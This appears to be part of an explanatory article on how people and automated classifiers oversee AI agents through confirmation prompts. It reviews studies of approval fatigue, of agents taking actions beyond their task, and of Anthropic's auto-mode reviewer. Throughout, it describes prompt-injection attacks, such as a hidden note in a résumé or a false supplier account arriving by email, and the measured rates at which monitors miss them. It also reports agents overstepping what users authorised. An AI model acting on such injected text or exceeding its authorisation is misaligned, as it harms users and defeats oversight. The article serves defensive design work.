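#### Anthropic's planted command

The testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

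That fall is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a finance manager. Anthropic also published the study to justify changing its default. The result is still hard to dismiss, because nearly nine in ten testers approved obviously dangerous commands.

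#### Compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people do realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate. In nine scenarios, the researchers compromised what the agent read, remembered or did. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation. Three-quarters of participants were confident they could perceive AI risks, but fewer than one in ten noticed the attack. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they paid attention to the agent's process and overlooked its content.

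This is a harder test than a confirmation prompt, which makes it clear that people have a decision to make. It is more like a manager reading the invoice assistant's monthly report.

#### Actions outside the task

In Yan's study, people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action. Of the extra actions, this group allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, but to announce publicly that the user was travelling only 20.6% of the time. About a third of the group allowed it to buy travel insurance, delete an old timesheet or read bank transactions.

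Some of these approvals aren't failures, since a user may be glad of a call to the airport they didn't ask for. Yan counts any approved action outside the task as overreach the user failed to stop, so the results may understate how well people protect themselves. The payment to the false Harlow account is not ambiguous in this way, because no manager would want it.

#### Why the results differ

The share of harmful requests probably explains much of the gap between the studies. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, while participants should have refused seven of Yan's 18 actions and half of those in the study by Hossain and colleagues. People who keep finding harmful requests have a reason to keep checking for them. The invoice assistant's manager might approve several hundred genuine payments before seeing a false one, which is closer to Anthropic's test. Hossain and colleagues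 expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

Watching an agent work poses different problems from answering confirmation prompts. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But they looked mainly at the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

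### What the payment prompt should show

Suppose the manager sees the question "Pay Harlow Paper $4,200 for its June invoice?" The supplier, amount and invoice are all correct, so approving it is reasonable. The fraud is in the account number, which the prompt leaves out. Adding the number wouldn't help much by itself, since few managers know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. The prompt needs to compare it with the ledger and show where it came from, for example:

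| Part of the prompt | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Original request | Pay this month's approved supplier invoices |
| Proposed payment | $4,200 to Harlow Paper for its approved June invoice |
| Account | Ends in 7731, but the ledger lists an account ending in 2048 |
| Source of the new account | An email received on June 9 from an address not in the ledger |
| Effect | Harlow's usual account receives nothing |
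| How to check | Call Harlow on the phone number in the ledger |

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the ledger, the mailbox and the proposed payment. If the assistant wrote them, it might describe the new account as verified based on the attacker's email. The phone number also has to come from the ledger, since a number from the email could connect the manager to the attacker.

#### The evidence for fuller prompts

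Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea on an attack that can be even harder to spot. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and filename all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

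Their system records what the agent actually does and tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, then

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

where *L* is the set of sources behind a file. The new file inherits all the sources of everything that went into it. When the agent asks to send report.csv, the prompt can therefore state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, but places the statement on the same screen as the user's original instruction and lets the reviewer compare them.

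Each of four groups of 20 people used a different version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
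| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for this is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence display, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it.

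Neither version worked well when a violation depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with each version. The attack through the false supplier portal also depends on earlier steps, because the account number passes from a website into the assistant's notes and then into a payment. A confirmation prompt that gave the source as "saved notes" would hide the website.

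A consequence statement can also be wrong or missing. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations. With the fullest prompt, people rejected 75.8% of unsafe actions. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that about 68% of unsafe actions would be both detected and rejected. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests and people may reject some unsafe actions without the statement. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice when a confident summary is mistaken.

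Extra reading time matters less for the invoice assistant than for a coding agent. At 33 seconds each, eleven payments would take the manager about six minutes a month. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people's work and are easy to verify, and a trusted phone number on the screen makes verification easy. They also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. A standing line such as "Check all payments carefully" could therefore be worse than no warning.

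### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts when there are too many, designers can save them for high-stakes actions. The invoice assistant could pay without asking when the account matches the ledger, and ask the manager only about a changed account or an unusual amount. The manager would then see a prompt only a few times a year, so seeing one would suggest that something was different.

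In Yan's study, cutting the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18, including those for all seven actions outside the task. This group approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. However, both groups' sessions were too short to cause much fatigue.

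#### Standing rules

People in Yan's third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. When asked about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8% of them. In total, the group blocked only 97 of 245 actions outside the task.

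People who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, so the remaining decisions came disproportionately from more permissive people. That can't explain the whole result, because the group also blocked less overall. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already taken care of safety, though Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also weaker because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone after the initial random assignment.

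The company's rule that payments may go only to ledger accounts is closer to a "never" rule than an "ask" rule. It excludes all other accounts before an attacker can present the manager with a plausible story.

#### Plans and reversible actions

A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. The manager might approve a plan like the ledger program that CaMeL could run, making one decision instead of eleven and seeing how the steps fit together. But if the plan were only "pay each supplier", the manager could approve it before the false Harlow email arrived and never have a chance to notice the new account.

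Confirmation prompts matter less when people can undo the action. Claude Code's automatic reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside a project, because developers can review and reverse them through version control, which keeps earlier copies. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also consider whether they can reverse an action and work out afterwards what happened. The company could hold payments to new accounts for two days. The manager could then reconsider a decision made in seconds, but the hold would protect the money only if somebody checked the account during that time.

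### Anthropic's auto mode

In auto mode, software approves routine actions so that the user doesn't have to. Besides the probes that flag injected text, it uses a classifier that judges the agent's proposed actions before they run:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project.
2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which errs towards blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, a model reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
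4. If that model blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This isolates it from text that could mislead it, much as Google isolates Chrome's critic. Anthropic reported these error rates in early 2026:

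| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Data theft allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also causes the classifier to miss a larger share of dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

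#### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Having them review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the total blocked from 937 to only 943. If the two safeguards were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people and the classifier seem to find some of the same commands difficult.

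Results from real use show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

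In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode or other added safeguards, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models themselves. The reviewer in Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

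Auto mode does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The scenarios do not represent ordinary work, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is poor at judging consent. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, which cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

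Automated reviewers do seem to reduce interruptions. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats using its own reviewer interrupt the user at all.

#### High-stakes actions

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one study caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if a reviewer who gets an occasional, well-explained request pays more attention than a tester who answers dozens in an afternoon. The studies of prompt design suggest that such a reviewer could do much better, but their participants knew their job was to approve or deny actions, and many of the requests they saw were bad.

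A classifier like auto mode's would also have trouble judging the payment to Harlow, because it couldn't determine whether the account number came from the ledger or from an email. The company would still need to compare account numbers with the ledger to decide which payments to show the manager.
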